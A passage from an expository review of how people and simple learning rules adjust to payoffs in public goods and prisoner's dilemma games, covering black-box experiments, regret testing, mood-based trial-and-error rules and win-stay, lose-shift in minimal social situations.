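Contributions that stay near 50% for 16 rounds could mean that people cannot learn in these conditions, or that they need more time. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, tested this with 222 new participants. They also replaced the hidden human groupmates with computerised ones that contributed a random number of coins from 0 to 20.

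Human groupmates who are also learning could make the task harder or easier. If everyone in a group gradually contributes less, each player's contributions and payoffs fall together, which makes contributing look profitable. But contributions also vary less as they approach zero, which makes the cost of one's own contribution easier to see. Computerised groupmates that never learn remove both effects.

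In the 16-round games, the rate of learning with human groupmates did not differ significantly from the rate with computerised groupmates in any of the three cases. In the easy case, average final inputs were 3.0 coins with humans and 4.7 with computers. In the hard cases, they were all close to 10. These results show that people can learn from their payoffs when nobody around them is learning. They do not establish that people learn equally fast with humans and computers, and Burton-Chellew and West note that the two versions of the easy case might have diverged in a longer game.

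In the hard cases, 40 rounds made a clear difference:

| Case, with computerised groupmates | Final input after 16 rounds | Final input after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players, MPCR 0.8 | 9.4 coins | 6.2 coins |
| 12 players, MPCR 0.4 | 9.7 coins | 5.4 coins |

The rate of decline did not differ significantly between the short and long games, so people were probably learning in both, but too slowly for it to show in 16 rounds. At the end, the experimenters asked whether there was a best number of coins to put in and, if so, what it was. The correct answer was 0. Somewhat over half in each group thought there was a best number. At an MPCR of 0.8, their average answer was 8.9 coins after the short game and 3.5 after the long one. In the groups of 12, it was 8.0 and 4.0.

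Suppose a player varied its input evenly over the whole range against these random groupmates and fitted a straight line to its payoffs. The estimated cost of contributing would reach twice its standard error after about 4 rounds in the easy case, 20 in the group of 12, and 130 in the group of three with an MPCR of 0.8. People in the last case had lowered their inputs well before round 130, but they didn't need statistical certainty to do so. After 40 rounds, the fitted line would slope the right way about 87% of the time, so most players who acted on this weak evidence would move towards the best response, and a minority would move away from it.

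### The decline in 237 published games

Contributions also tend to fall in ordinary public goods experiments, where people know they are in a group. Burton-Chellew and West collected 237 such games with an MPCR below 1 and groups of 2 to 100 people, from 129 studies with 17,940 participants. On average, contributions began at 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

The question was whether contributions fell faster where players had more influence. The regression's outcome was the average contribution in each round, and its explanatory variables included the round number, players' influence in the game and the product of the two. The product shows whether the change in contributions over time depends on influence. The regression also controlled for the number of rounds, whether players knew which round was the last, whether groups stayed together, and what players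 learned about their groupmates.

Contributions fell faster in games with more influence. The coefficient on the product was −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.58 to −0.31). The paper gives no unit for this coefficient, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Influence predicted the decline better than group size and MPCR entered separately, and the simulated correlations predicted it better still. In the model that uses those correlations, contributions fall about 1.2 percentage points more per round in a game with a correlation of −0.7 than in one with −0.2.

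In 27 of the games, players also saw what each groupmate contributed and earned, which makes the best response much easier to find. Everyone in a group receives the same share of the fund, so within any round a player who contributed 5 coins less than a groupmate earned exactly 5 more. The correlation between contributions and earnings across the group is therefore always −1, however large the group or high the MPCR. A player's influence over its own payoff should then matter less. Burton-Chellew and West found that the link between this influence and the rate of decline was significantly weaker in these games than in the other 210. Contributions fell about as fast as the model predicts for a game in which a player's own payoffs are a perfect guide.

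*Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, by Fiala and Suetens, reports a compatible pattern from 71 studies of public goods games with fixed groups. Showing what everyone earns lowers contributions, while showing what everyone chooses tends to raise them. The two analyses probably draw on many of the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmation. Still, someone who fully understood the rules could work out everyone's earnings from their choices, and would have no reason to react differently to the two displays.

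In the ten games with an MPCR above 1, where learning should raise contributions, the change over time was more positive where influence was greater. The regression implies a difference of about 0.6 percentage points a round between the games with the least influence (4.8%) and the most (11.1%). Changes this small are unsurprising. Raising the return also raises the effect of every groupmate, so influence in these games can never exceed 1/N, however high the return. Burton-Chellew and West suggest that the rise was also slow because contributing too little in these games still yields a profit, and people may notice a missed profit less than a loss.

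### Other explanations for the pattern

A regression across studies compares experiments that different researchers designed for different purposes. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, warns in its handbook that such comparisons are observational even if every study was randomised, because nobody randomly assigned participants to the different studies. Experiments with large groups may also differ from those with small groups in their instructions, subject pools or stakes, and controls remove only recorded differences. Cochrane also advises having at least ten studies for each characteristic tested, a minimum that 129 studies easily meet but ten games with an MPCR above 1 barely do.

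Averages can also mislead about what individuals do. A steady decline of 2.4 points a round could come from everybody contributing slightly less each time, or from a few people in each round dropping to zero for good. The published averages are consistent with both, and a relationship between group averages need not hold for the individuals within the groups.

Group size and MPCR might also affect contributions by some route other than learning. With a higher MPCR, a contribution costs less and helps the others more, so people may be more willing to go on contributing. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* (van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020) varied the MPCR within a single online experiment. Its 648 participants played ten rounds in groups of three, with new groupmates each round and a full explanation of the rules. At the lowest MPCR, 0.367, average contributions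 fell from 38% to 17%. At the highest, 0.833, they fell only from 68% to 61%. Influence was 46% at the lowest MPCR and 9% at the highest, so payoff-based learning predicts this difference in decline. But contributions also rose with the MPCR in the first paid round, when players had only two practice rounds to learn from. Van den Berg and colleagues leave the cause of the different declines open, and suggest that what players saw their groupmates do may have played a part.

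But higher benefits do not always make people more generous. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, asked people in groups of four to make a single decision. Doubling the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.8 left average contributions almost unchanged, with an estimated difference of −0.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). This counts against the simplest version of the generosity explanation, but higher benefits could still make people more patient with free-riders over many rounds.

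Group size can also matter without any learning. In another one-time game, *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) compared groups of 4 and 40 at the same MPCR of 0.5, and the larger groups contributed more. This result concerns the level of contributions, not how fast they fall, but it shows that people who know the size of their group may respond to it directly.

The black-box experiments are the best answer to these objections. Participants knew neither the group size nor the MPCR, and most did not know that anyone else benefited from their coins, so neither number could have made them more generous or more patient. They still learned more slowly when the signal was weak. In the regression, contributions in ordinary games decline in the pattern one would expect if weak signals slowed learning there too. The regression cannot show how much of any particular decline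 comes from learning and how much from people losing patience with free-riders.

### Slow learning that resembles cooperation

The groups that learned least in the black boxes also earned the most relative to full free-riding. In all three cases, a player would have ended a round with 20 coins if nobody had contributed. In the last round with human groupmates, average earnings work out at 20.6 coins in the easy case, 34 in the small groups with the higher MPCR, and 59 in the groups of 12. Members of the groups of 12 each gave up about 6 coins a round on average because they had not found the best response, and the others benefited by accident. Someone who saw only the contributions and earnings might well mistake this for successful cooperation.

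In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth show how much noise alone can prolong this kind of cooperation. Their participants were fully informed and played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new opponent. Defecting was worth 7 cents more than cooperating, whatever the opponent did. One group received the amounts in the payoff table, from 0.5 to 17.5 cents. For another group, the same numbers were percentage chances of winning a dollar, so the expected payoffs were the same but each round was much less informative.

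When payoffs were certain, cooperation fell to about 10% within 20 rounds. With the lottery, it took about 180 rounds to fall that far. An experimenter who stopped after 100 rounds would have found more cooperation in the lottery group and might have looked for a social explanation. A third group received payoffs without a lottery but also saw the results of lotteries that did not affect them. Its members behaved like the first group, so the delay came from the noise in the payoffs and not from the extra information.

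With fixed partners, the same noise had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, Bereby-Meyer and Roth had people play 20 games of ten rounds each, keeping the same partner within a game. When payoffs were certain, participants learned to cooperate early in a game and defect near the end, and first-round cooperation rose from 61% in the first game to 93% in the last. With the lottery, it rose only from 40% to 48%, not a significant change. Players who had just cooperated with a cooperating partner did so again 83% of the time if they had won their lottery, but only 68% of the time if they had lost. Each lapse made cooperation less rewarding for the partner, so one player's slow learning also slowed the other's.

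## Trial-and-error rules that reach equilibrium, and how people search

A learner with noisy payoffs can reduce the noise by keeping its behaviour fixed for a long time and averaging the results. Foster and Young's regret testing rule does this with one strategy at a time. The player keeps a strategy until an alternative looks clearly better, then draws a new one at random.

### Regret testing

Foster and Young describe a player with a shelf of hats. Every hat contains the same number of tickets, each naming an action, so a hat with one "cooperate" ticket and three "defect" tickets represents the strategy of cooperating 25% of the time. They divide play into long blocks of rounds called days.

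1. In each round, the player draws a ticket from the current hat, takes the action on it and puts the ticket back.
2. At random moments the telephone rings. During a call, the player ignores the hat and picks an action at random, with equal probability for each.
3. At the end of the day, the player works out the average payoff from the rounds off the phone, and the average payoff that each action brought during calls. If an action did better during calls than the hat did, the difference is the player's estimated regret at not having taken that action all day.
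4. If any regret is larger than a fixed tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random, and every hat has some chance. Otherwise the player keeps the old hat for another day.

In the running example, a player whose hat gives a probability p of cooperating earns 3q + 1 − p on average, where q is the partner's cooperation rate. Defecting during calls earns 3q + 1. The regret about defecting is therefore p, whatever the partner does, and the regret about cooperating is always zero. If the averages are accurate, the player keeps a hat only when its cooperation rate is no higher than the tolerance. Four tickets to a hat allow five possible hats, and at a tolerance of 0.2 the player keeps only the one with no tickets for cooperating.

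Say both players start with the hat that always cooperates. Each earns nearly 3 a round but finds that defecting during calls earned 1 more, so both throw their hats away. If every hat is equally likely to be drawn next, each player has a one-in-five chance per day of drawing the one that always defects. On average, a player finds it after five days, and both have it after about seven. The search stops there, because cooperating during calls now earns 1 less than defecting. They would earn 3 each if both switched back to the cooperating hat, but regret measures only what a player could have gained by switching alone.

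The averages contain errors. If a day has 2,000 rounds and the phone rings in one round out of ten, a player defects in about 100 of the phone rounds each day. The partner may cooperate unusually often in those rounds because of its own phone calls. The player then concludes that defecting earns more than the current hat, and discards the hat even though it also always defects. When both players are already defecting, each makes this mistake about once in 200 days. Foster and Young show that the chance of such a mistake falls exponentially as the day gets longer.

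Their theorem covers every finite two-person game. For any ε, the players' behaviour at any sufficiently late time is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the tolerances and the rate of phone calls are small enough, the hats hold enough tickets and the days are long enough. The players never know they have reached one, because neither can see the other's payoffs or actions. The proof shows that they take much less time to get near an equilibrium than to leave it.

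The hardest part is showing that both players reach equilibrium at the same time, because they could keep taking turns searching. When neither player has a dominant action, the dissatisfied player will eventually draw a hat that makes the other dissatisfied too. Both then redraw, and they may land on an equilibrium together. The argument is easier in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who happens on the dominant action keeps it for a very long time, which gives the other time to find the best response.

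The players never settle permanently, because a run of bad luck can always dislodge them. Foster and Young therefore add a version in which the players tighten all the settings very slowly, and behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-person game. Even in this version, a player with two actions keeps track of only seven numbers.

However, it needs an enormous amount of time. Foster and Young give settings that are sufficient for the theorem. Suppose payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, which in the running example allows each player to cooperate as much as 40% of the time. A single day must then last about 7 × 10¹⁷ rounds under those settings, or about 21 billion years at one round per second. The bound has to work for almost any two-person game, and the small example above shows that particular games need far less time, but the theorem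 is about what is possible in principle.

Germano and Lugosi (2004), in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, extend the result to almost all games with any finite number of players. Their main change is that satisfied players also redraw their strategies occasionally, so the group never stops exploring. When the players suitably lengthen the blocks and tighten the tolerances, their strategies converge with probability 1 to a single Nash equilibrium. A version of the procedure works for players who see only their own payoffs and do not know that anyone else is involved. It still requires some coordination, because everyone has to use the same settings and start each block at the same time.

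### Moods and benchmarks

Young wanted a rule that doesn't require players to average their payoffs over long periods. In his rule, interactive trial and error, each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is in one of four moods.

| Mood | What the player does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Repeats the benchmark action, with rare experiments | Adopts an experiment only if it pays more than the benchmark. If the payoff changes without an experiment, becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall |
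| Hopeful | Repeats the benchmark action | Content with a higher benchmark payoff if the rise lasts, content as before if the payoff returns to the benchmark, watchful if it drops below |
| Watchful | Repeats the benchmark action | Discontent if the fall lasts, content if the payoff returns to the benchmark, hopeful if it rises above |
| Discontent | Picks an action at random | With some probability, becomes content and takes the latest action and payoff as benchmarks |

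The moods let a player respond differently to two situations. If the player tries a new action and it turns out to be no better, the player goes back to the old one. If the payoff from the player's current action falls because somebody else changed theirs, the player waits a round and, if the loss persists, starts to search at random.

Suppose two content players are both cooperating, with benchmark payoffs of 3. One experiments with defecting, receives 4 and adopts defection. The other receives 0 and becomes watchful, then receives 0 again and becomes discontent. It then acts at random, which soon makes the defector discontent too. The random search that follows could end in any combination of actions, including mutual cooperation.

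The difference lies in how easily the players leave each combination. At mutual defection, a player who experiments with cooperating receives 0 instead of 1 and returns to defecting. The partner is briefly hopeful, but becomes content again when its payoff returns to 1 in the next round. The pair leaves mutual defection only after two experiments, either in the same round or by one player in consecutive rounds. If each content player experiments in 1% of rounds, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and mutual defection about 3,300. Two experiments in the same round would take the pair straight to mutual cooperation, but only for another 50 rounds or so.

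The general theorem rests on the same comparison. A single well-chosen experiment can move players away from a combination that is not an equilibrium, but leaving a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, takes at least two. In any game with a pure equilibrium, players who experiment rarely enough can therefore spend any desired share of rounds short of 100% at one. With three or more players, Young also requires that the players outside any group be able to affect the payoff of someone in it. In his counterexample, one player's payoff never changes, so that player stays content with an action that leaves the other two with no pure equilibrium.

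A simpler rule is enough for the prisoner's dilemma. Young recalls an earlier one in which players experiment occasionally and keep the new action only if it pays more. This rule reaches pure equilibria in all potential games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The moods matter in games where best responses can cycle.

Both rules compare individual payoffs, so they are better suited to games where the same combination of actions always gives the same payoffs. If a lottery decided the payoffs, as in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's noisy treatment, a player following Young's rule would keep becoming hopeful or watchful even though nobody had changed their actions. Regret testing uses long days to average out this noise.

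### A change that selects cooperation

*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) keeps the benchmarks but uses only two moods, content and discontent. A content player repeats its benchmark action, apart from extremely rare experiments, and stays content as long as its payoff matches the benchmark. If its action or payoff differs from the benchmark, for better or worse, the player accepts the new action and payoff as benchmarks with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the new payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number. Otherwise it becomes discontent. A discontent player acts at random in every round and uses the same formula to decide whether to accept the result, so a higher payoff makes it more likely to become content.

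For two discontent players to settle at once, both must accept. The probability of that is ε^(2−u₁−u₂), which depends only on their total payoff. Dividing the payoffs of the running example by 5 and setting ε to 0.01 gives these figures:

| Outcome that the players hit on | Scaled payoffs | Chance that both accept it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.5% |
| One defects | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4% |
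| Both defect | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.06% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, any experiment changes both players' payoffs, so one experiment is normally enough to set off a new random search, whatever outcome the players had settled on. All settled outcomes therefore last about equally long, and the players spend most of their time in the one they accept most readily, which is mutual cooperation. By a rough calculation, at this value of ε both players cooperate in about three quarters of all rounds and both defect in about 2%.

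Marden and colleagues prove that the share of time spent at the outcome with the highest total payoff approaches 1 as ε approaches zero, in every game where no group of players is cut off from the others' influence. This outcome need not be an equilibrium. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 0, both players cooperate almost all the time when ε is close to zero.

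A player who always defects against this learner earns less than one who follows the same rule, even though the rule involves no threats. Against constant defection, the learner would still settle on one action for long stretches, but it would settle more readily on defecting, which earns it 1 instead of 0, and would cooperate only about 28% of the time. With the payoffs in the running example, the defector would then earn about 1.9 a round, whereas two players who both follow the rule earn about 2.7 each.

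The rule maximises the total payoff, which does not always mean that both players cooperate. If T + S were larger than 2R, the rule would select an outcome in which one player exploits the other, and the exploited player would accept this as long as nobody experimented. Marden and colleagues have engineering applications in mind, where the total is what matters. In a wind farm, for example, turbines take wind from one another in ways that engineers understand poorly, and the operator wants to maximise the farm's total power.

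Another payoff-only rule, in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010), selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that can only be mutual defection. Players with the same information can therefore end up almost always defecting or almost always cooperating, depending on how they respond to a change in their payoffs.

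### Limits on what any rule can achieve

Hart and Mas-Colell's first impossibility result concerned smooth, deterministic adjustment. They later allowed players to randomise but limited their memory to a fixed number of past rounds (work summarised by Foster and Young, and by Young alone). For small enough ε, no uncoupled rule of this kind converges with probability 1 to ε-equilibrium behaviour in all finite two-person games, even though the players see one another's actions.

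Equilibrium is hard to reach in games whose only equilibria are mixed, meaning that players have to randomise. For games with a pure equilibrium, Hart and Mas-Colell found a simple rule that reaches one. If no player has changed its action in the last two rounds and a player's own action is a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise it picks at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players end up defecting permanently. But to use the rule, a player has to see the others' moves and know its own payoff table.

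Regret testing avoids the impossibility result in two ways. The player's current hat comes from a past random draw, so behaviour is not a fixed function of recent rounds. The basic theorem also guarantees only that the players will probably be near equilibrium at any late date, not that they will stay there. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) recounts that the earlier result on smooth adjustment depended on a limit on the number of variables in the process. The paper shows that without this limit, any game with a mixed equilibrium has a payoff-based process that converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points.

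In *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012), Babichenko proved that no payoff-only rule with finite memory can make the share of rounds at a pure equilibrium converge to 1 in almost all games that have one. Young's theorem is compatible with this, because his players never stop experimenting and so always spend a small share of rounds away from equilibrium. Babichenko also found that such a rule does exist if play only has to reach approximate equilibria.

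None of this prevents mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant and even simple reinforcement can lead to it. Speed is the more serious problem. According to Germano and Lugosi, the time their procedure needs grows at least exponentially with the number of players and the number of actions each one has. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) likens the task to a communication problem in which each participant starts with only part of the data. Players who don't know one another's payoffs have to discover through play whatever the equilibrium depends on, which can be a lot in a large game.

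Under the welfare-selecting rule of Marden and colleagues, even two players with two actions can take very long to leave an outcome they have settled on. When ε is 0.01, a settled outcome lasts at least 5,000 rounds on average. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises the share of mutual cooperation from about three quarters to about 95%, but each outcome then lasts at least 50 million rounds. A pair that settled on mutual defection would stay there far longer than any experiment or working relationship lasts.

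### How people search without information

Foster and Young present regret testing as a contribution to theory and warn against reading it as a description of behaviour. Young doesn't offer the moods in his learning rule as an empirical model either. But the rules share features that researchers can look for in people, such as keeping the same strategy while payoffs hold up and searching more widely when they fall.

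Nax and colleagues looked for them in the two public goods games described earlier, with rates of return of 1.6 and 6.4. Across 16 sessions, 236 people each made 80 decisions, in four games of 20 rounds. The computer formed new groups of four in every round. Each person played both games as a black box, without being told the rules, and both with the rules explained, in an order that varied by session. The main analysis, published in 2016, uses the eight sessions that began with the black box, with 4,960 decisions by people who had not yet seen the rules. The instructions described the box much as Burton-Chellew and West's did.

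The researchers compared what people did after their payoff had fallen with what they did after it had held steady or risen:

| | After a fall | After no change or a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
| Standard deviation, counting no change as zero | 13.7 coins | 11.1 coins |
| Standard deviation of actual changes only | 15.6 coins | 13.6 coins |
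| Returned to the old contribution after trying a new one | 21% | 8% |

The two rows of standard deviations come from different versions of the study. The 2015 working paper counts decisions to stay put as changes of zero, while the published article leaves them out. A passage in the working paper's discussion also reverses the rates of staying put, with more people staying after a fall. The counts of decisions, which are the same in both versions, confirm the figures in the table.

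All the differences are statistically significant and in the direction the rules imply. Under Young's rule, a content player goes back after a failed experiment, and a discontent one searches widely. Nax and colleagues also isolated cases in which people had made the same contribution twice in a row, so only their unseen groupmates could have changed the payoff. People were then 13 percentage points more likely to try something new after their payoff fell than after it rose. Young's watchful and hopeful moods apply to this situation.

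A model by Nevo and Erev, developed for people choosing repeatedly between gambles, predicts that surprising rises and falls in payoff both make people more likely to change what they do. The results agree with this prediction for falls but are inconclusive for rises, partly because payoffs in this game vary so much that it is hard to say which ones would be surprising.

In other respects, people's behavior was far from what the theorems assume. They changed their contribution in 72% of rounds, whereas the theorems apply to players who experiment very rarely. They also searched unevenly. Half of all contributions were multiples of ten, which make up only 5 of the 41 possible amounts. The study establishes several regularities in how people search, but it did not fit any of the rules to the data, so it can't show that people follow one of them, let alone that they would reach equilibrium in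 other games.

### Which way people move

Contributions are amounts, so a player can also learn whether to raise or lower them. When people raised their contribution and their payoff fell, they lowered the contribution by 6.5 coins on average the next time they changed it. If the payoff had held steady or risen, they lowered it by only 1.6. When they lowered their contribution and their payoff fell, they next raised it by 5.5 coins, compared with 2.5 otherwise. Nax and colleagues call this directional bias, although on average people still reversed direction after success, just by a smaller amount.

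Some of this bias could arise without any learning. If people chose contributions at random in the low-return game, the largest increases would be the most likely to reduce their payoffs. They would also be the most likely to be followed by a large drop, because they tend to end at high contributions, which have further to fall. In the high-return game, contributing more raises one's payoff, so random choices would produce a slight bias in the opposite direction. Nax and colleagues find the bias at both rates of return, which suggests that people were responding at least partly to their payoffs.

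Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber proposed a stronger version in 2013. In their directional model, a player's next contribution is closer to whichever of the last two earned more. Someone who gave 10 coins, then 20, and earned less the second time should next give less than 15. In the working paper, Nax and colleagues report that their black-box data from the low-return game, the part most comparable with Bayer's experiment, support this version too. In a dilemma, a player following this rule tends to drift towards free-riding, because giving less raises the player's payoff if the others don't change their contributions. If they do, comparing payoffs can lead the player to adjust in the wrong direction.

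People who knew the rules searched in much the same way. In the two informed treatments, they saw either their groupmates' contributions alone or their groupmates' earnings as well. In both, they kept the same contribution more often overall than in the black box, but after a fall in payoff they were still more likely to change it, and their changes were still larger and more varied. However, in the high-return game, people who saw only contributions were no more likely to go back to an old contribution after a fall. And although the directional bias after an increase remained clear, the bias after a reduction was small and not statistically significant.

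Someone who had worked out the dominant action would have no reason to respond to last round's payoff. Nax and colleagues conclude that some people behave as if they were still in the black box. But when a player's payoff fell in the informed treatments, it was often because groupmates had given less, which the player could see. Players who gave less because others did would produce part of the same pattern without learning from payoffs, and only the black box treatment rules out this explanation.

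## Cooperating without knowing that another player exists

In the black-box public goods games, a player's contribution affected their own payoff, though the groupmates' choices often hid the effect. Psychologists have studied a more extreme case, in which a player's choice has no effect on their own payoff. Some pairs still learn to cooperate, although neither person knows that the other exists.

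### The minimal social situation

Sidowski, Wyckoff and Tabory ran the first experiment of this kind in 1956. Siegel (1976), in *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*, describes how two students sat in separate booths, each with two buttons, a counter, and electrodes on one hand. One button gave the other student a point, and the second gave them a shock. Each student believed they were taking part alone and tried to score as many points as possible. When the shocks were strong, the share of responses that gave the partner a point rose to about 65% by the end of the session, but it did not rise when the shocks were weak.

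Sidowski and colleagues called this the minimal social situation. The game behind it is known as mutual fate control. If a reward is worth 1 and a punishment 0, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 |

*Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) gives an everyday example. Two parents each pack a snack for their own child, and the children share their snacks at school. Each child is allergic to one of the snacks that the other parent might pack. A parent's choice therefore decides whether the other parent's child falls ill, but doesn't affect their own child.

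The two rows of the table are identical, so every action is a best response to anything the other player might do. Every pair of strategies, pure or mixed, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and best-response reasoning can't predict what the players will do. Averaging one's payoffs doesn't help either. If the other player cooperates with probability q, both actions give an average payoff of q, and a learner using Leslie and Collins's corrected estimates ends up choosing each with equal probability. Two such learners get an average of 0.5 each per round, although they could get 1.

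### Win-stay, lose-shift

Thibaut and Kelley suggested in 1959 that people in this situation follow a rule now known as win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats an action that has just brought a reward and switches after a punishment. The first choice is arbitrary, and the player needs to remember only the last action and its payoff.

If both players follow the rule exactly, there are four possible sequences:

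| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Only the first cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Only the second cooperates | Both defect | Both cooperate |

When only one player cooperates, that player receives a punishment and switches to defecting. The defector receives a reward and goes on defecting. Now both receive punishments, so both switch to cooperating, and from then on neither has a reason to change.

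### Groups arranged in a ring

Researchers extend the game to larger groups by seating the players in an imaginary ring, where each player's choice rewards or punishes only the next player round. Write 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A player whose neighbour chose 0 gets a reward and keeps the same value, and a player whose neighbour chose 1 gets a punishment and changes value. One formula covers both cases:

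new value = own value + neighbour's value (modulo 2),

where modulo 2 means that 1 + 1 counts as 0.

Applying the formula twice gives the player's own starting value, plus twice the neighbour's, plus that of the player two places away. Twice anything is 0 modulo 2, so after two rounds each player's value is its starting value plus that of the player two places away. By the same argument, after four rounds it is the starting value plus that of the player four places away, and after eight rounds, the starting value plus that of the player eight places away.

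In a group of four, counting four places from any player leads back to that player. Each player's value after four rounds is therefore twice its starting value, which is 0, so everyone cooperates from the fifth round at the latest. Everyone also ends up cooperating in any other group whose size is a power of two.

In other groups, most starting states never lead to full cooperation. A group that reaches full cooperation stays there, so everyone must still be cooperating after some large number of rounds that is a power of two. This happens only if each player started with the same action as the player that many places away. In an odd-sized group, repeated steps of that length reach every player, so all must have started with the same action. In a group of six, the steps reach only every second player, so 4 of the 64 starting states lead to full cooperation. Coleman, Colman and Thomas proved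 the general result in 1990.

Three players who start from (1, 0, 0) show what happens otherwise. The first player's payoff depends on the third, the second's on the first, and the third's on the second:

(1, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 1) → (1, 1, 0) → …

From the second round on, two players always defect, and the three states repeat forever. Each player is rewarded in only one round out of three, compared with one in two if they tossed coins. Rare errors would occasionally let the group escape this cycle, but a single error would also end full cooperation. If all players were equally likely to make errors, three players would spend about a quarter of their time in full cooperation and cooperate in half of all choices, so the average alone would not distinguish them from players choosing at random.

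Cooperation also depends on whether players move simultaneously or take turns. When they take turns, each player cooperates if their own last move matches the other's latest move, and defects if the two differ. Unless both begin by cooperating, the sequence repeats defect, defect, cooperate forever. Kelley and colleagues tested this in 1962. Siegel reports that pairs who did not know about each other did better when they moved simultaneously than when they alternated. Delaying the feedback in simultaneous games did not slow learning, so the longer wait between moves does not explain the difference.

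### The same rule in the prisoner's dilemma

A pair in the prisoner's dilemma goes through the same sequences if each player counts T and R as wins and P and S as losses. In the running example, any threshold between 1 and 3 separates wins from losses. A player gets 3 or 4 when the other cooperates and 0 or 1 when the other defects, so a win still means that the other player cooperated. Two players who follow the rule exactly therefore reach mutual cooperation by the third round, whatever they do first.

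When both players cooperate, neither is playing a best response, since each could earn 4 instead of 3 by defecting. The averaging learners discover this because they compare the payoffs of the two actions. A player using win-stay, lose-shift compares its latest payoff only with a threshold, so the advantage of defecting doesn't affect its choice.

Biologists and game theorists often call the rule Pavlov. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines it as cooperating if and only if both players made the same move in the previous round. A learner that observes only its own payoffs can behave exactly this way without seeing the other player's move or knowing which of its own two actions is the cooperative one. A player using tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, has to know which action is cooperative.

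The rule also restores cooperation after a mistake. Suppose both players are cooperating and one defects by accident. That player earns 4 and its partner earns 0. In the next round both defect and earn 1 each, and then both return to cooperating. Over the two rounds, the player who made the mistake earns 5 instead of 6, and the partner earns 1 instead of 6. Two players using tit-for-tat would instead take turns exploiting each other until another mistake happened.

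Defecting against the rule brings a partner 1 more now and 2 less in the next round, so a forward-looking partner would gain nothing by defecting on purpose if the next round counted at least half as much as the current one. The partner faces much the same incentive as it would against a player who makes threats, though the learner makes none. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* compares the 16 deterministic rules that depend only on the previous round. Three of them sustain full cooperation against a copy of themselves when errors are rare, and of these only win-stay, lose-shift can be a Nash equilibrium. This requires the benefit to the other player to be at least twice the cost of cooperating. The running example meets this condition, since cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3.

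The rule does badly against a player who always defects. The learner cooperates and gets 0, switches to defecting and gets 1, which still counts as a loss, and switches back. It averages 0.5 a round, half of what it would earn by always defecting, while the defector averages 2.5. In mutual fate control, the same alternation would not lower the learner's payoff.

Against a player who always cooperates, a learner who defects once by accident receives a payoff of 4 and keeps defecting. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that this was an advantage in their simulations of evolving populations. Unconditional cooperators could not spread among players using the rule, and so could not make the population vulnerable to defectors. The simulations track which strategies spread through a population, but they do not model how an individual comes to use one.

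The order of moves matters here, as it does in mutual fate control. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable (a few players with another strategy cannot take over) when players move simultaneously. When players take turns and sometimes make errors, every stable cooperative strategy in the paper's model requires some randomising.

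### The early experiments

Most early studies of pairs found learning, though much less than the exact rule predicts. Colman and colleagues put the typical rate of cooperation at about 75% after 200 rounds, with a few pairs settling on permanent cooperation. In two experiments by Kelley and colleagues, 11 of 30 pairs and 12 of 22 pairs solved the problem. In 1966, Rabinowitz, Kelley and Rosenblatt presented the task as predicting which of two lights would come on, and only three of about 20 pairs succeeded.

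These researchers also checked whether people followed the rule, and found that people tended to repeat an action after a reward but were no more likely than chance to switch after a punishment. In Siegel's own study of 19 pairs of children in the first three school grades, ten pairs learned to cooperate without any help, yet the children's choices matched the rule only about half the time at first, and the match did not improve significantly. Siegel suggests that the children were trying a variety of rules. But of five pairs whom the experimenter told to follow win-stay, lose-shift, four cooperated immediately.

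Evidence on larger groups was mixed. In 1970, Smith and Murdoch tested 32 groups of three and 32 groups of four. Eleven groups of three solved the problem, and no group of four did. The exact rule predicts that every group of four will succeed, but only a quarter of the groups of three. However, 25 groups of four gave more rewards in the second half of the experiment than in the first, compared with 14 groups of three, which fits the prediction better.

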